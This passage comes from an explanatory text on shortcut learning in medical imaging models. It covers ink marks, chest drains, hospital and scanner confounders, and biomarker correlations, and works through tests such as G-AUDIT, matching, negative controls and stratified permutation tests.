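For the ink marks this is (58 − 17) / 107, or 38.3 percentage points. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired results, shows whether chance could explain the imbalance. Its statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. The totals of 58 and 17 fix the difference between b and c but not their separate values. The least favourable possibility is that all 17 moles flagged without ink lost their flag when the ink was added, which would make c 17 and b 58. Even then the statistic is 22.4, far beyond what chance would produce.

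The sum b + c is also worth reporting. If ink made a model flag 20 more benign moles and stop flagging 20 others, specificity would stay the same even though the ink had changed the result for 40 moles. Investigators should count melanomas separately, because removing a cue from photographs of melanomas shows how many the model would miss without it.

Researchers can only use a perturbation test to check a cue they already suspect. Ink is easy to see and easy to add to a photograph, but traces of image compression are neither. A model that passes a test with violet ink may still be affected by black pen marks.

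Altering an image may also make it look unnatural, which could affect the model's output. Winkler and colleagues largely avoided this problem by drawing on real skin with ink and photographing it again. Most developers have only stored images and must edit them with software. A pasted ruler may have the wrong lighting, and erasing ink may leave an unusually smooth patch of skin. The output might then change because of the editing, or stay the same because the pasted ruler doesn't resemble a real one. As a precaution, developers can compare the edit's effect with that of irrelevant edits of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did with random patches when they exchanged the markers on chest X-rays.

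### Searching the dataset for possible shortcuts

In *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration introduced G-AUDIT, a method for finding possible sources of bias in a dataset before anyone trains or evaluates a diagnostic model. G-AUDIT builds on *Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for medical images alone, whose developers used hundreds of trained models to check that it could find nearly imperceptible artefacts. The figures given for G-AUDIT come from the 2025 preprint, though *npj Digital Medicine* published the study in 2026.

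G-AUDIT needs the model's input X, the label Y and a list of recorded attributes A, such as the patient's age or the year of the photograph. It calculates two quantities for each attribute. Utility is the amount of information that the attribute gives about the label:

Utility = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a share p of patients have a diagnosis, its entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is highest, at 1 bit, when half of them have it. In the two-hospital example, knowing the hospital reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis from 1.00 bits to 0.38 bits, so the hospital's utility is 0.62. Drenkow and colleagues also adjust for the agreement expected by chance.

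Detectability measures how well a model could recover the attribute A from the input X. To calculate it, a developer uses cross-validation to train and test a separate model that predicts A from X, then measures how much information the predictions give about the true values of A.

The disease itself can inflate an attribute's detectability. If older patients have more melanomas, a model could partly predict age by recognising melanoma, even if the image had no other sign of age. Drenkow and colleagues therefore train separate attribute models on malignant and benign cases when the disease shapes the input, as it does in a photograph. They don't split the cases this way when the input helps to determine the outcome, because doing so could create a false association. Among patients who died, for instance, those without injuries are more likely to have had a serious disease, even if injuries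 and disease are unrelated in the population.

An attribute is a likely shortcut only if it scores high on both utility and detectability, as with the hospital in the pneumonia X-rays. Drenkow and colleagues plot the attributes on these two measures and rank them relative to one another. They set no threshold for danger because the values aren't easily comparable between datasets.

The skin images came from ISIC 2019, a public collection of 25,331 photographs. Diagnoses were reduced to malignant or benign, and images with missing attributes were left out.

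| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The three attributes with the highest values describe the photograph rather than the patient. The networks could recover the original height and width even though the researchers had resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels. Drenkow and colleagues suggest that these attributes stand in for the type of camera or the clinic. Skin colour had a utility of zero, so it could not serve as a shortcut to the diagnosis in this collection. A model might still make more errors on dark skin.

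None of the seven attributes records whether an image contains a ruler or ink. Drenkow and colleagues write that G-AUDIT would automatically detect cues that researchers had previously found by inspecting images, such as watermarks or treatment devices visible in X-rays. It can do this only if someone has recorded which images contain them. Developers therefore still have to decide which attributes to record, although they no longer have to guess which of those matter.

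For a yes-or-no attribute and a diagnosis that half the patients have, even a utility of 0.05 means that the two agree in about 63% of cases, compared with 50% by chance. To estimate how much harm this could do, Drenkow and colleagues added an artificial mark to images so that the mark agreed with the diagnosis in a chosen share of cases. They trained diagnostic models on these images and tested them on others in which the mark always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark's utility matched that of year, height or width, AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is an approximate upper bound on the harm, because the mark was fully detectable and no real clinic would have it on exactly the wrong patients.

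The second dataset contained 5,201 short passages from medical records, in which models had to detect stigmatising language about patients. In two of the three tasks, on compliance and appearance, the medical specialty that produced a passage had a higher utility than the patient's race or sex. A model that relied on specialty could still treat groups of patients differently, because all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black. In the third task, on patients' credibility and obstinacy, all three attributes had low utility.

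The third dataset was a table of 34,386 intensive care records used to predict death. Many of the most detectable attributes were whether particular values were missing. A missing temperature, for example, was easy to detect because the table contained a negative number in its place. Use of a ventilator or of drugs that raise blood pressure was also highly detectable. In the worst case, some attributes could lower AUROC by up to 0.2.

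Drenkow and colleagues also checked whether detectability predicts what a trained model retains. They froze a network trained to predict death, replaced its last layer, and trained only the new layer to predict each attribute. The attributes this layer recovered best were mostly those with high detectability, with a rank correlation between 0.75 and 0.92 for the six types of model used to measure detectability. But a network can retain an attribute without using it for its predictions, and some attributes are legitimate evidence. Patients on ventilators are more likely to die, for example, while a missing temperature may reflect only how a ward keeps its records. G-AUDIT can rank both as risks, and Drenkow and colleagues leave it to people who know the field to decide which is a flaw in the data.

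## Chest drains, hip fractures and other traces of care in X-rays

Ink beside a mole reflects what a doctor suspected, and an X-ray can also show how the doctor then treated the patient. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out and is easy to see on an X-ray. Hospital archives therefore contain many X-rays of pneumothoraces that doctors had already found and treated.

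Suppose a test set contains 200 patients with a pneumothorax, 160 of whom have a chest drain, and 1,000 patients without a pneumothorax, 10 of whom have a drain for another reason, such as fluid around the lung. Suppose also that the model has learned to predict a pneumothorax whenever a drain is visible.

| | Ill, flagged (TP) | Ill, missed (FN) | Not ill, flagged (FP) | Not ill, unflagged (TN) |
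|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drain | 160 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| No drain | 0 | 40 | 0 | 990 |
| All | 160 | 40 | 10 | 990 |

The rule has an accuracy of 95.8% (1,150/1,200) and a specificity of 99% (990/1,000), but it misses all 40 untreated patients, the ones who most need an alert.

The shortcut makes specificity high, since hardly anyone without a pneumothorax has a drain. Specificity also can't reveal the missed cases, because it is calculated only from people without a pneumothorax. Sensitivity does include the missed cases, but its value of 80% looks ordinary. A reader would probably assume that the model misses one in five patients of every kind, when the patients it misses are exactly those without a drain.

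### Groups hidden inside a label

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) found a milder version of this problem in a real network. They use "hidden stratification" to mean that a labelled class contains distinct unlabelled groups, and that a model may perform much worse on some of them than on the class as a whole.

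A radiologist reviewed the errors of a reproduction of CheXNet, a network trained on the NIH chest X-rays, and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it had missed had no chest drain. He then recorded whether each pneumothorax in the test set had a drain, and 80% did.

| Pneumothoraces | AUROC | Sensitivity at 50% specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 94% | not given |
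| With a drain | 0.94 | 99% | 90% |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 85% | 60% |

At the cut-off that gave 50% specificity, the network missed 1% of pneumothoraces treated with a chest drain and 15% of those without one. The difference in positive predictive value is harder to interpret, because positive predictive value rises with prevalence and pneumothoraces with drains were four times as common as those without.

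The overall AUROC doesn't quite match the other figures. If the researchers compared both groups with the same patients without a pneumothorax, the overall AUROC should be 0.8 × 0.94 + 0.2 × 0.77, or about 0.91. They may have used different comparison patients for each group.

The gap also doesn't prove that the network used the drain as a cue. Untreated pneumothoraces are often small, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues acknowledge that radiologists commonly miss them too, so a network that ignored drains might also do worse on them. Erasing the drain from an image, a perturbation test like the one with ink, would help separate the two explanations. But 0.77 is the relevant figure for a hospital that wants to find untreated patients, whatever the cause of the gap.

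Later studies found similar gaps. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), a network trained on 24,000 images had an AUROC of 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* reports that CheXNet performed poorly on pneumothoraces without chest tubes and notably better as the proportion with tubes rose.

*Pneumothorax and chest tube classification on chest x-rays* (2020) reports comparable performance on X-rays with and without chest tubes. But its test set had only 39 pneumothoraces without a tube and 156 with one. If the model found 80% of those 39, the margin of error would be 13 percentage points, so the test could miss a substantial difference between the two groups.

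Measuring the gap requires drain labels, which the large public collections don't include. *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) closely reproduced the original result with labels from a network trained to detect drains. Researchers still rely on such networks. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026) warns that its automatic drain labels may contain errors. The drain detector in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 images, so the researchers discarded every X-ray for which its prediction was uncertain. Random errors in the drain labels would mix treated and untreated patients and make the gap look smaller than it is.

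### Three ways to look for them

The radiologist found the drains by error auditing, which means looking for patterns in a model's mistakes. This takes less work than labelling every possible group, but it depends on what the auditor notices, and a rare group may produce too few errors to stand out.

Another method, schema completion, is to decide in advance which groups matter and label them all. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues applied it to a network from Adelaide that detected hip fractures with an AUROC of 0.994. The network found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones, which are the ones a radiologist is most likely to need help with. In MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled only "normal" or "abnormal", a network had an AUROC of 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for degenerative joint disease. The original labels marked only 60% of the joint disease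 cases as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues don't think this gap matters much clinically, because joint disease is rarely an urgent or unexpected finding.

To test what causes such gaps, they also used CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 everyday pictures in 20 classes, each made up of five known groups. When they removed three-quarters of the dolphin pictures from the training data, accuracy on marine mammals as a whole fell by 4 percentage points, but accuracy on dolphins fell by 14.

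The remaining method searches for groups automatically:

1. Take all the test images in one class, such as pneumothorax, and record the network's internal representation of each.
2. Use a clustering procedure to sort the images into two to five clusters with similar representations.
3. Compare the error rates of the clusters, and pick a pair with clearly different rates.
4. Ask a doctor to look at the images in both clusters and work out what distinguishes them.

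For pneumothorax, 17% of the images in the high-error cluster had drains, compared with 84% in the low-error cluster. A doctor would probably have noticed this difference without any drain labels. The method failed on MURA, where implants appeared in 29% of one cluster and 26% of the other. The method can find a group only if the network represents that group differently from the rest.

The abstract reports relative performance differences of "over 20%" on clinically important groups, while the introduction says "up to 20%". The AUROC is higher with a chest drain than without one, and the relative difference is 22% if the group without drains is the baseline, or 18% if the group with drains is.

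### What a hip X-ray reveals about the hospital

Other traces of care are much harder to see than a drain, which is visible to anyone who looks for it. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues collected 23,602 hip X-rays from 9,024 patients at Mount Sinai. Of these X-rays, 3% showed a fracture. They tested whether a network could use the image alone to predict the fracture, five facts about the patient (such as age or a recent fall) and 14 facts about the hospital's procedures (such as the scanner or the urgency of the order).

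The network predicted all 20 variables better than chance. It predicted whether a doctor had marked the order as a priority (AUROC 0.79) about as well as it predicted fracture (0.78). It predicted the scanner's model (1.00) and manufacturer (0.98) better than either.

These facts could serve as shortcuts because most were associated with fracture. A model that used only data about the hospital's procedures, limited to what staff knew when they took the X-ray, predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.89, and adding the image didn't improve it. Presumably staff send patients they suspect of having a fracture to particular departments and scanners, so a patient's route through the hospital reflects much of what staff already think.

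### Matching patients with and without fractures

Badgeley and colleagues couldn't simply remove this information from the images, because they didn't know which pixels carried it. Instead, they changed the test set. For each X-ray with a fracture, they chose one without a fracture from a patient who was as similar as possible on the recorded facts. To measure similarity they used Gower's method, which averages the differences over all K facts:

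d(i, j) = (1/K) × Σ dₖ(i, j)

For a category such as the scanner, dₖ is 0 if the two X-rays match and 1 if they don't. For a number such as age, dₖ is the difference divided by the range in the data. The researchers paired each fracture with the closest available X-ray and used no X-ray twice.

With perfect matching, half the X-rays with any given combination of scanner, urgency, age and so on show a fracture. A model that relies only on those facts then has an AUROC of 0.5, while one that detects the fracture itself should still do well.

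The counts behind the table come from the 2018 preprint of the same title by Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018).

| How the researchers chose X-rays without a fracture | AUROC | Sensitivity | Specificity | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 | 75% | 77% | 49 of 209 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 | 78% | 66% | 68 of 198 |
| Matched on all facts about the patient | 0.67 | 75% | 55% | 95 of 209 |
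| Matched on patient and hospital procedures | 0.52 | 74% | 37% | 128 of 204 |

Sensitivity barely changed because all four test sets contained the same 207 X-rays with fractures and the cut-offs were nearly identical. Specificity fell by more than half because the new patients without fractures otherwise resembled those with fractures. In the last row, the model flagged 74% of the X-rays with a fracture and 63% of those without one. Its AUROC was no better than chance, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.58.

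Researchers who matched on age and sex alone, as some do, would have missed the problem, at least if they looked only at the AUROC.

Full matching reduced the test set from 5,970 X-rays to 411 and the number of scanners from 11 to 6. By the usual formula, the margin of error for specificity is 1.1 percentage points with all 5,763 fracture-free X-rays and 6.6 points with the 204 that were matched. The true margins are wider because many patients contributed several X-rays. If fractures had been common, the researchers might also have had to discard some X-rays with fractures for lack of suitable matches.

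Each additional fact also makes a close match harder to find. Ten yes-or-no facts allow 1,024 combinations, and for many of them there may be no patient without a fracture to match. Matching can't control for anything the hospital didn't record.

The model had a specificity of 74% on the full Mount Sinai test set, so the figure of 37% shouldn't be read as a forecast for that hospital. Matching tests whether the model can distinguish patients who can't be distinguished by the recorded facts. This can be harder even for a sound model, because X-rays of patients who have fallen and have fragile bones may be more difficult to read. A moderate drop in performance after matching would therefore be weak evidence of a shortcut, while a drop to chance is much stronger evidence.

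The result applies to this network, not to hip fracture detection in general. The researchers wanted to compare many models quickly, so they shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers. Only 572 training images showed a fracture, which they suggest may be one reason the model relied on other information. They also tested the Adelaide network, which used a close-up of the hip joint at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels and had twice as many training images. Its AUROC was 0.99 both before and after matching, although the researchers had fewer facts to match on. This same network missed 10% of subtle fractures, so it didn't work equally well for everyone.

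### When the doctor already knows what the model inferred

Badgeley and colleagues argue that it doesn't matter if a fully autonomous model uses facts about the patient and the hospital, because they improve its predictions. That seems too generous, since a new scanner or a change in how staff prioritise patients could make those predictions worse. They are more convincing when they worry about models that advise a radiologist, who already knows much of this information and may count it twice.

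Suppose a doctor starts from the 3% prevalence of fracture in these data and triples the odds because the X-ray was ordered urgently, which raises the probability to 8.5%. The model then gives a high score, which also triples the odds, but only because it has detected that the X-ray was urgent. If the doctor treats the score as new evidence and triples the odds again, the probability becomes 22%, even though the score adds no information beyond the urgency of the order.

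To imitate such a doctor, the researchers combined the image model's output with the facts about the patient as if the two were independent. This gave an AUROC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model trained on both together. The loss is small, but AUROC would not reflect the error if counting the evidence twice raised many probabilities from 8.5% to 22% without changing their order.

### Beer and refried beans

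Matching requires detailed records, which many public collections lack. Another test, called a negative control, is a comparison in which a sound method should find nothing. It requires only a second label that the images can't plausibly reveal. The developer uses the same images, data split and type of network, but trains the network to predict this second label. If it succeeds on held-back patients, the data contain correlations that a network can use without detecting disease.

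Brandon Hill and colleagues (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people avoided beer or refried beans. They used over 25,000 images, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a research collection funded by the US National Institutes of Health. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives AUROCs of 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. The beer result is not far below the 0.78 that the Mount Sinai network reached for fractures, so an AUROC of that size is poor evidence that a model has learned anything medical.

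*AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, published by the researchers' own institution, Dartmouth Health, points to differences in X-ray equipment and markers of the clinical site as cues. These would help a network predict diet if eating habits differ between the places where people had their X-rays. Attempts to remove such cues were only marginally successful. Hill said that when the team stopped a network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored. The networks could also predict the year an X-ray was taken.

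Knee X-rays may contain some information about diet, however. On average, men drink more beer than women and have larger knees, so a network could predict beer drinking partly from anatomy. That would still be a shortcut, but one unrelated to the equipment. A developer who wants to detect equipment cues should choose a label unrelated to age, sex and weight, or compare people who are similar in all three.

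A network that predicts bean consumption by recognising the clinic might still diagnose arthritis from the joint, so a negative control also doesn't measure how much of a medical model's performance comes from shortcuts. But the result makes independent testing more important for other models built on the same images, and such testing is rare. *Promises and limitations of deep learning for predicting knee osteoarthritis progression*, a systematic review from 2026, found that only nine studies (27%) had tested their models on independent data. Eight of those nine used the same outside research collection, which has some of the same limitations. Five more were described as externally validated, but their test data came from a held-back Osteoarthritis Initiative site, where staff followed the same imaging protocol.

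### Machines of the same model

A network may be able to recognise where an image came from even when the images are taken with a common protocol and identical equipment, as Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026) show in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*. Photoacoustic imaging sends pulses of light into tissue and records the sound the tissue produces as it absorbs them, which can reveal blood oxygen levels. The researchers examined four devices of the same make and model and found differences in noise, laser energy and damaged sensors.

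They then tried to correct these differences in images from patients. The corrections removed much of the visible interference and reduced a statistical measure of how strongly the images depended on the device from 0.440 to 0.189. But a network could still identify the device with an AUROC of 1.0. Even from a patch of 3 × 3 millimetres, about 1% of the image, its AUROC was 0.98 with all the wavelengths of light and 0.74 with only one.

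To test whether a diagnostic model would use these fingerprints, Bender and colleagues trained networks to detect peripheral artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that usually affects the legs. They varied the correlation between device and disease, φ, which is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 or −1 if the device predicts the diagnosis perfectly. If half the patients are ill and each of two devices examines half of them, a φ of 0.5 or −0.5 means that 75% of the patients on one device are ill and 25% on the other. By the same formula as for the pneumonia X-rays, a model that recognised only the device would have an AUROC of 0.75.

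A network trained on images with φ = −0.5 did well on test images with the same or a stronger correlation, but its AUROC declined steadily as the correlation weakened or reversed. It tended to classify patients imaged on one device as ill and those imaged on the other as healthy. When the training correlation was perfect, sensitivity and specificity each differed by 100 percentage points between the devices, as they did between the two hospitals with the marker in the corner.

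The network trained on data with no correlation between device and disease performed about equally well on both devices and in every test set. Researchers planning a new study can therefore examine the same proportion of ill patients on each machine, so that the traces each machine leaves in its images don't predict the disease.

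## Tumour biomarkers predicted from tissue slides

Researchers cannot control which mutations occur together in a tumour, although they can control which patients are examined on which machine. This is a problem for models that predict cancer biomarkers, the molecular features that help doctors choose a treatment. Laboratories normally identify biomarkers by sequencing a tumour's DNA or RNA, or by staining the tissue for a particular protein. *Deep Learning-Based Prediction of Molecular Tumor Biomarkers from H&E*, a 2022 review, explains that these tests are expensive and slow, and that small samples may not contain enough tissue. Pathologists already routinely stain thin slices of tumour with two dyes, haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), and examine them under a microscope. Developers scan these slides and train models to predict the molecular test result from the image. *Artificial Intelligence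 for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, a 2026 review, covers 110 such studies.

Some molecular changes do alter how tissue looks. In microsatellite instability (MSI), a fault in DNA repair lets short repeated stretches of DNA change length. Colorectal tumours with MSI often contain many immune cells, a lot of mucus or solid sheets of tumour cells. They also often have a mutation in the gene BRAF. A model can therefore predict BRAF mutations fairly well by recognising MSI, a shortcut based on real biology rather than on an object in the image such as a ruler or metal token.

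### Predicting BRAF mutations from MSI

In *Assessing genotype−phenotype correlations in colorectal cancer with deep learning*, Gustav, van Treeck and colleagues (2025) trained a model on slides from 731 patients to predict many biomarkers at once. They tested it on 645 patients from two other cohorts.

| | BRAF mutation | No BRAF mutation |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | 96 | 81 |
| No MSI | 39 | 429 |

Suppose a rule predicts a BRAF mutation in every tumour with MSI and in no others. Its accuracy on these patients would be 81.4% (525/645), its sensitivity 71.1% (96/135) and its specificity 84.1% (429/510). Among patients with MSI, its specificity would be 0%, and among those without MSI, its sensitivity would be 0%.

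By the formula used for the two hospitals, the rule's AUROC is 0.776. The real model's was 0.78. The rule has an advantage, however, because it uses the true MSI status, which the model had to infer from the image (with an AUROC of 0.93). Of all pairs of one mutated and one unmutated tumour, 59.8% have MSI only in the mutated tumour, 4.6% have it only in the unmutated one, and 35.6% have the same MSI status in both. If the signs of MSI are equally clear with and without a BRAF mutation, a model that used nothing else would have an AUROC of

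0.598 × 0.93 + 0.046 × 0.07 + 0.356 × 0.5 = 0.74

The remaining 0.04 may come from signs of the BRAF mutation itself. That would fit the results of Gustav and colleagues, who report AUROCs of 0.60 to 0.70 for mutations in patients without MSI and describe this as minimal discrimination.

The model gave one tumour with MSI but no BRAF mutation a score of 0.99 for MSI and 0.95 for BRAF, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing MSI from the biomarkers that the model learned to predict barely changed the AUROC for BRAF, which went from 0.77 to 0.76 in one test cohort and from 0.83 to 0.82 in the other. A model can learn what MSI looks like from BRAF labels alone if they largely coincide with MSI labels.

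### Performance within strata in four cancers

Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026), in *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, looked for this problem in 8,221 patients with breast, colorectal, lung or endometrial cancer. They first measured how strongly the biomarkers depend on one another, using odds ratios. For the colorectal patients in the table above, the odds ratio between BRAF mutation and MSI is

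(96 × 429) / (81 × 39) = 13.0

An odds ratio of 1 means two biomarkers are unrelated, and a value below 1 means they tend not to occur together. Dawood and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to check whether chance could explain each association, and corrected for testing many pairs.

They then trained several kinds of model. CLAM divides a slide into small tiles and learns how much weight to give each one. SlideGraph∞ also uses the tiles' relative positions. After a reviewer's criticism, they added TITAN, a general-purpose network trained on 330,000 slides and their pathology reports. They fed TITAN's numerical summary of each slide into two simpler models, one predicting a single biomarker and the other predicting all of them together.

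For each model, the researchers calculated AUROC over all test patients and within strata, groups of patients who share a feature such as another mutation or the tumour's grade (a pathologist's rating of how abnormal the tumour looks). Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File* gives the TITAN results for mutations in the gene TP53 in endometrial cancer. The training data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a large public collection of slides and genetic data. CPTAC is a separate collection.

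| Test patients | Model | AUROC, all grades | AUROC, high-grade tumours only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA | One biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| TCGA | All biomarkers together | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| CPTAC | One biomarker | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| CPTAC | All biomarkers together | 0.74 | 0.60 |

Grade explains only part of the performance in TCGA, since the AUROC was still 0.77 among high-grade tumours. The one-biomarker model's performance dropped more on CPTAC, even with all grades included. Predicting all biomarkers together improved performance on CPTAC, but not enough to make the model reliable.

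Another of the TP53 models had an AUROC of 0.70 for high-grade tumours in TCGA and 0.36 for those in CPTAC, so in CPTAC it usually ranked an unmutated tumour above a mutated one. Dawood and colleagues attribute this to TP53 mutations being more frequent in high-grade tumours in TCGA but less frequent in CPTAC. This can't be the whole explanation, because every tumour compared was high-grade. The model may have relied on finer differences in appearance within that grade, or there may have been too few patients for a stable result.

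A model can have a lower AUROC within one grade without using a shortcut. If a TP53 mutation itself makes cells look more abnormal, grade is partly an effect of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade removes evidence that a sound model would use. The poor results in CPTAC are more worrying, because the mutation's real effects on tissue should look much the same there.

### The stratified permutation test

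The AUROC in a small stratum can be low by chance. Dawood and colleagues therefore used permutation tests, which compare the real result with results from shuffled data. Such a test needs a prediction variable (here BRAF), a stratification variable (here MSI) and a statistic, for which they used AUROC. It can work as follows:

1. Calculate the model's AUROC for BRAF among patients with MSI.
2. Shuffle the MSI labels among the patients who have a BRAF mutation, then separately among those who don't. All patients keep their score and BRAF status, and the MSI group still contains 96 mutated and 81 unmutated tumours.
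3. Calculate the AUROC among the patients who now have the MSI label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are 9,999 shuffles, and count the number, k, that give an AUROC as low as the real one or lower.
5. Calculate the p-value, (k + 1) / 10,000.

If the model responds only to BRAF, its scores don't depend on MSI once BRAF status is fixed, and the real AUROC should be similar to the shuffled ones. The MSI rule fails this test because its real AUROC among patients with MSI is 0.5, while about 95% of shuffles would give a value between 0.73 and 0.82. No shuffle is likely to fall as low as 0.5, so the p-value would be 0.0001.

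Developers can also shuffle the BRAF labels within each MSI group, which tests whether the model has any information about BRAF beyond MSI. For the MSI rule, the overall AUROC stays at 0.776 after every shuffle, because the four counts in the table don't change. A model that also detects BRAF mutations should score higher with the real labels than with almost all the shuffled ones.

The p-value doesn't show why performance differs between strata. BRAF mutations might simply be harder to see in tumours with MSI, just as untreated pneumothoraces are often harder to see than those with a chest drain.

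### What tumour grade achieves alone

Pathologists already grade tumours, so a biomarker model is useful only if it adds information to the grade. The University of Warwick's press release on the study by Dawood and colleagues, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, gives "accuracy scores" of just over 80% for the AI systems and around 75% for grade alone. It doesn't name the metric, but the study used AUROC, so they are probably AUROCs of about 0.80 and 0.75, not shares of patients classified correctly. Dawood and colleagues describe the gain over grade and similar routine features as modest for several biomarkers.

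Tumour grade is legitimate medical evidence, unlike the hospital identity used in the pneumonia baseline, so it isn't a flaw for a model to use it. But a hospital gains little by paying for software that repeats what the pathologist has already written down.

The five-point gap is only a rough measure of what the image model adds to grade, because two predictors with the same AUROC can make mistakes on different patients, and combining them may work better than using either alone. To measure the added value, developers should fit one model to grade alone and another to grade plus the image model's score, then compare them on the same held-back patients. Badgeley and colleagues made this kind of comparison for hip fractures.

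### The reviewers' objections

One reviewer asked whether the results were specific to the chosen models, and pointed to work by McCaw and colleagues that reported good predictions from several variables together. Dawood and colleagues replied that such studies optimise overall accuracy and typically don't test whether it holds within subgroups. They also added the TITAN models, which performed worse within subgroups too. For example, these models were significantly worse at predicting whether a breast cancer has oestrogen receptors when the tumour had a mutation in the gene CDH1. The TITAN results answer the reviewer well, because models with such different designs are unlikely to share a weakness unless it comes from the data.

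Another reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations explained the results. Dawood and colleagues replied that the breast cancer patients with and without each biomarker were similar in age and sex, differed at most moderately in race, and differed more in tumour grade. They also trained separate models for each grade, which lowered the AUROC for TP53 from 0.84 to about 0.73. Among the 717 White patients, the AUROC for oestrogen receptors was 0.85 overall and 0.66 for grade 1 tumours.

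These checks are less convincing because a model trained on one grade has fewer patients to learn from, which could lower its AUROC even without a shortcut. The checks also leave out the hospital that supplied the slide, although they cover age, sex and race.

The same reviewer asked whether the models simply had too few training examples of each combination of mutations. Dawood and colleagues answered that more data wouldn't fully solve the problem, because researchers would need examples of nearly every plausible combination.

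Two reviewers questioned the study's clinical relevance. One thought it more theoretical than practical, and the other asked why an oncologist would accept a 90% accurate prediction when a standard test is available. Dawood and colleagues agreed that the models shouldn't replace molecular tests, but see uses for them in deciding whom to test, studying old samples with too little tissue left, and screening large collections for research. They declined to name an AUROC that would be high enough for clinical use, because it depends on prevalence, the cost of errors and what doctors do with the result.

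Only the third reviewer, who had called the paper excellent from the start, reported on the revised version. There is no record of whether the other two found the replies adequate.

### When a stable correlation is good enough

Gustav and colleagues are less troubled by the overlap between biomarkers. They describe the tissue changes associated with MSI as an "integrated phenotype rather than a confounder". If BRAF mutations and MSI occur together for biological reasons, a developer might reasonably ask why a model shouldn't use the link.

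The argument works for deciding whom to test first. In the colorectal test set, the MSI rule flags 177 of the 645 patients, of whom 54% have a BRAF mutation, compared with 8% of the rest. A laboratory that tested the flagged patients first would find 96 of the 135 mutations with 27% of the tests. The shortcut would do no harm if the laboratory later tested everyone else, but otherwise it would miss 39 patients with BRAF mutations, all without MSI.

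Triage also depends on how common MSI is, which ranged from 7% to 35% across the cohorts that Gustav and colleagues used. Suppose 7% of a clinic's patients have MSI, and BRAF mutations are as common within each MSI group as in the test set. The rule's sensitivity would then fall from 71% to 33% and its AUROC from 0.78 to 0.65, even though the biological link between MSI and BRAF mutations is unchanged. Its specificity would rise from 84% to 96% and its accuracy from 81% to 89%. A clinic that looked only at accuracy and specificity would conclude that the rule worked better there.

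The argument fails when doctors use the prediction to choose a treatment. MSI makes a tumour more likely to respond to immunotherapy. For tumours with the BRAF mutation V600E, doctors combine drugs that block the BRAF protein with drugs that block another protein, EGFR. If they used the MSI rule, they might give these drugs to 81 patients without a BRAF mutation and withhold them from 39 who have one. These 120 patients have either MSI or a BRAF mutation but not both, so telling the two apart matters most for them.

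A trial of a new drug would have a similar problem if researchers used the rule to find patients with BRAF mutations. Everyone in the trial would also have MSI, so the results wouldn't show how the drug works in patients without MSI. Dawood and colleagues recommend that, where possible, trials include patients in whom the biomarker of interest varies independently of related ones.

### The hospital's signature in a slide

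Slides also contain traces of the hospital that prepared them. Hospitals differ in whether they freeze tissue or preserve it in formalin, how long they stain it and which scanners they use. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) studied these differences in more than 3,000 TCGA patients with six types of cancer. A network could identify the hospital from the slide with an average AUROC between 0.964 and 0.998, depending on the cancer. A network that used only clinical features such as age and tumour stage averaged 0.623.

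Developers often try to remove such differences by adjusting the slides' colours. Howard and colleagues found that models could still identify the hospital after every method they tried, with an average AUROC above 0.85. They also added an artificial staining defect to 23 of 69 slides from a single hospital. A network picked out the altered slides perfectly, and its AUROC fell only to 0.934 after the images were converted to greyscale.

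Models could use the hospital as a shortcut because it also predicts biomarkers. Among TCGA's breast cancers, the shares with oestrogen receptors and with TP53 mutations differed significantly between hospitals. A model trained on TCGA could therefore predict TP53 mutations partly by recognising the hospital, which might be one reason the TP53 models did worse in CPTAC.

To measure the effect, Howard and colleagues compared ordinary cross-validation with preserved-site cross-validation, which keeps all of a hospital's slides in one fold. If developers assign whole hospitals to folds at random, one fold may receive most of the patients with the biomarker. Howard and colleagues therefore used an optimisation method, quadratic programming, to balance the folds. For K folds, one way to write the aim is to minimise

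Σₖ Σ_c (n_ck − N_c / K)²

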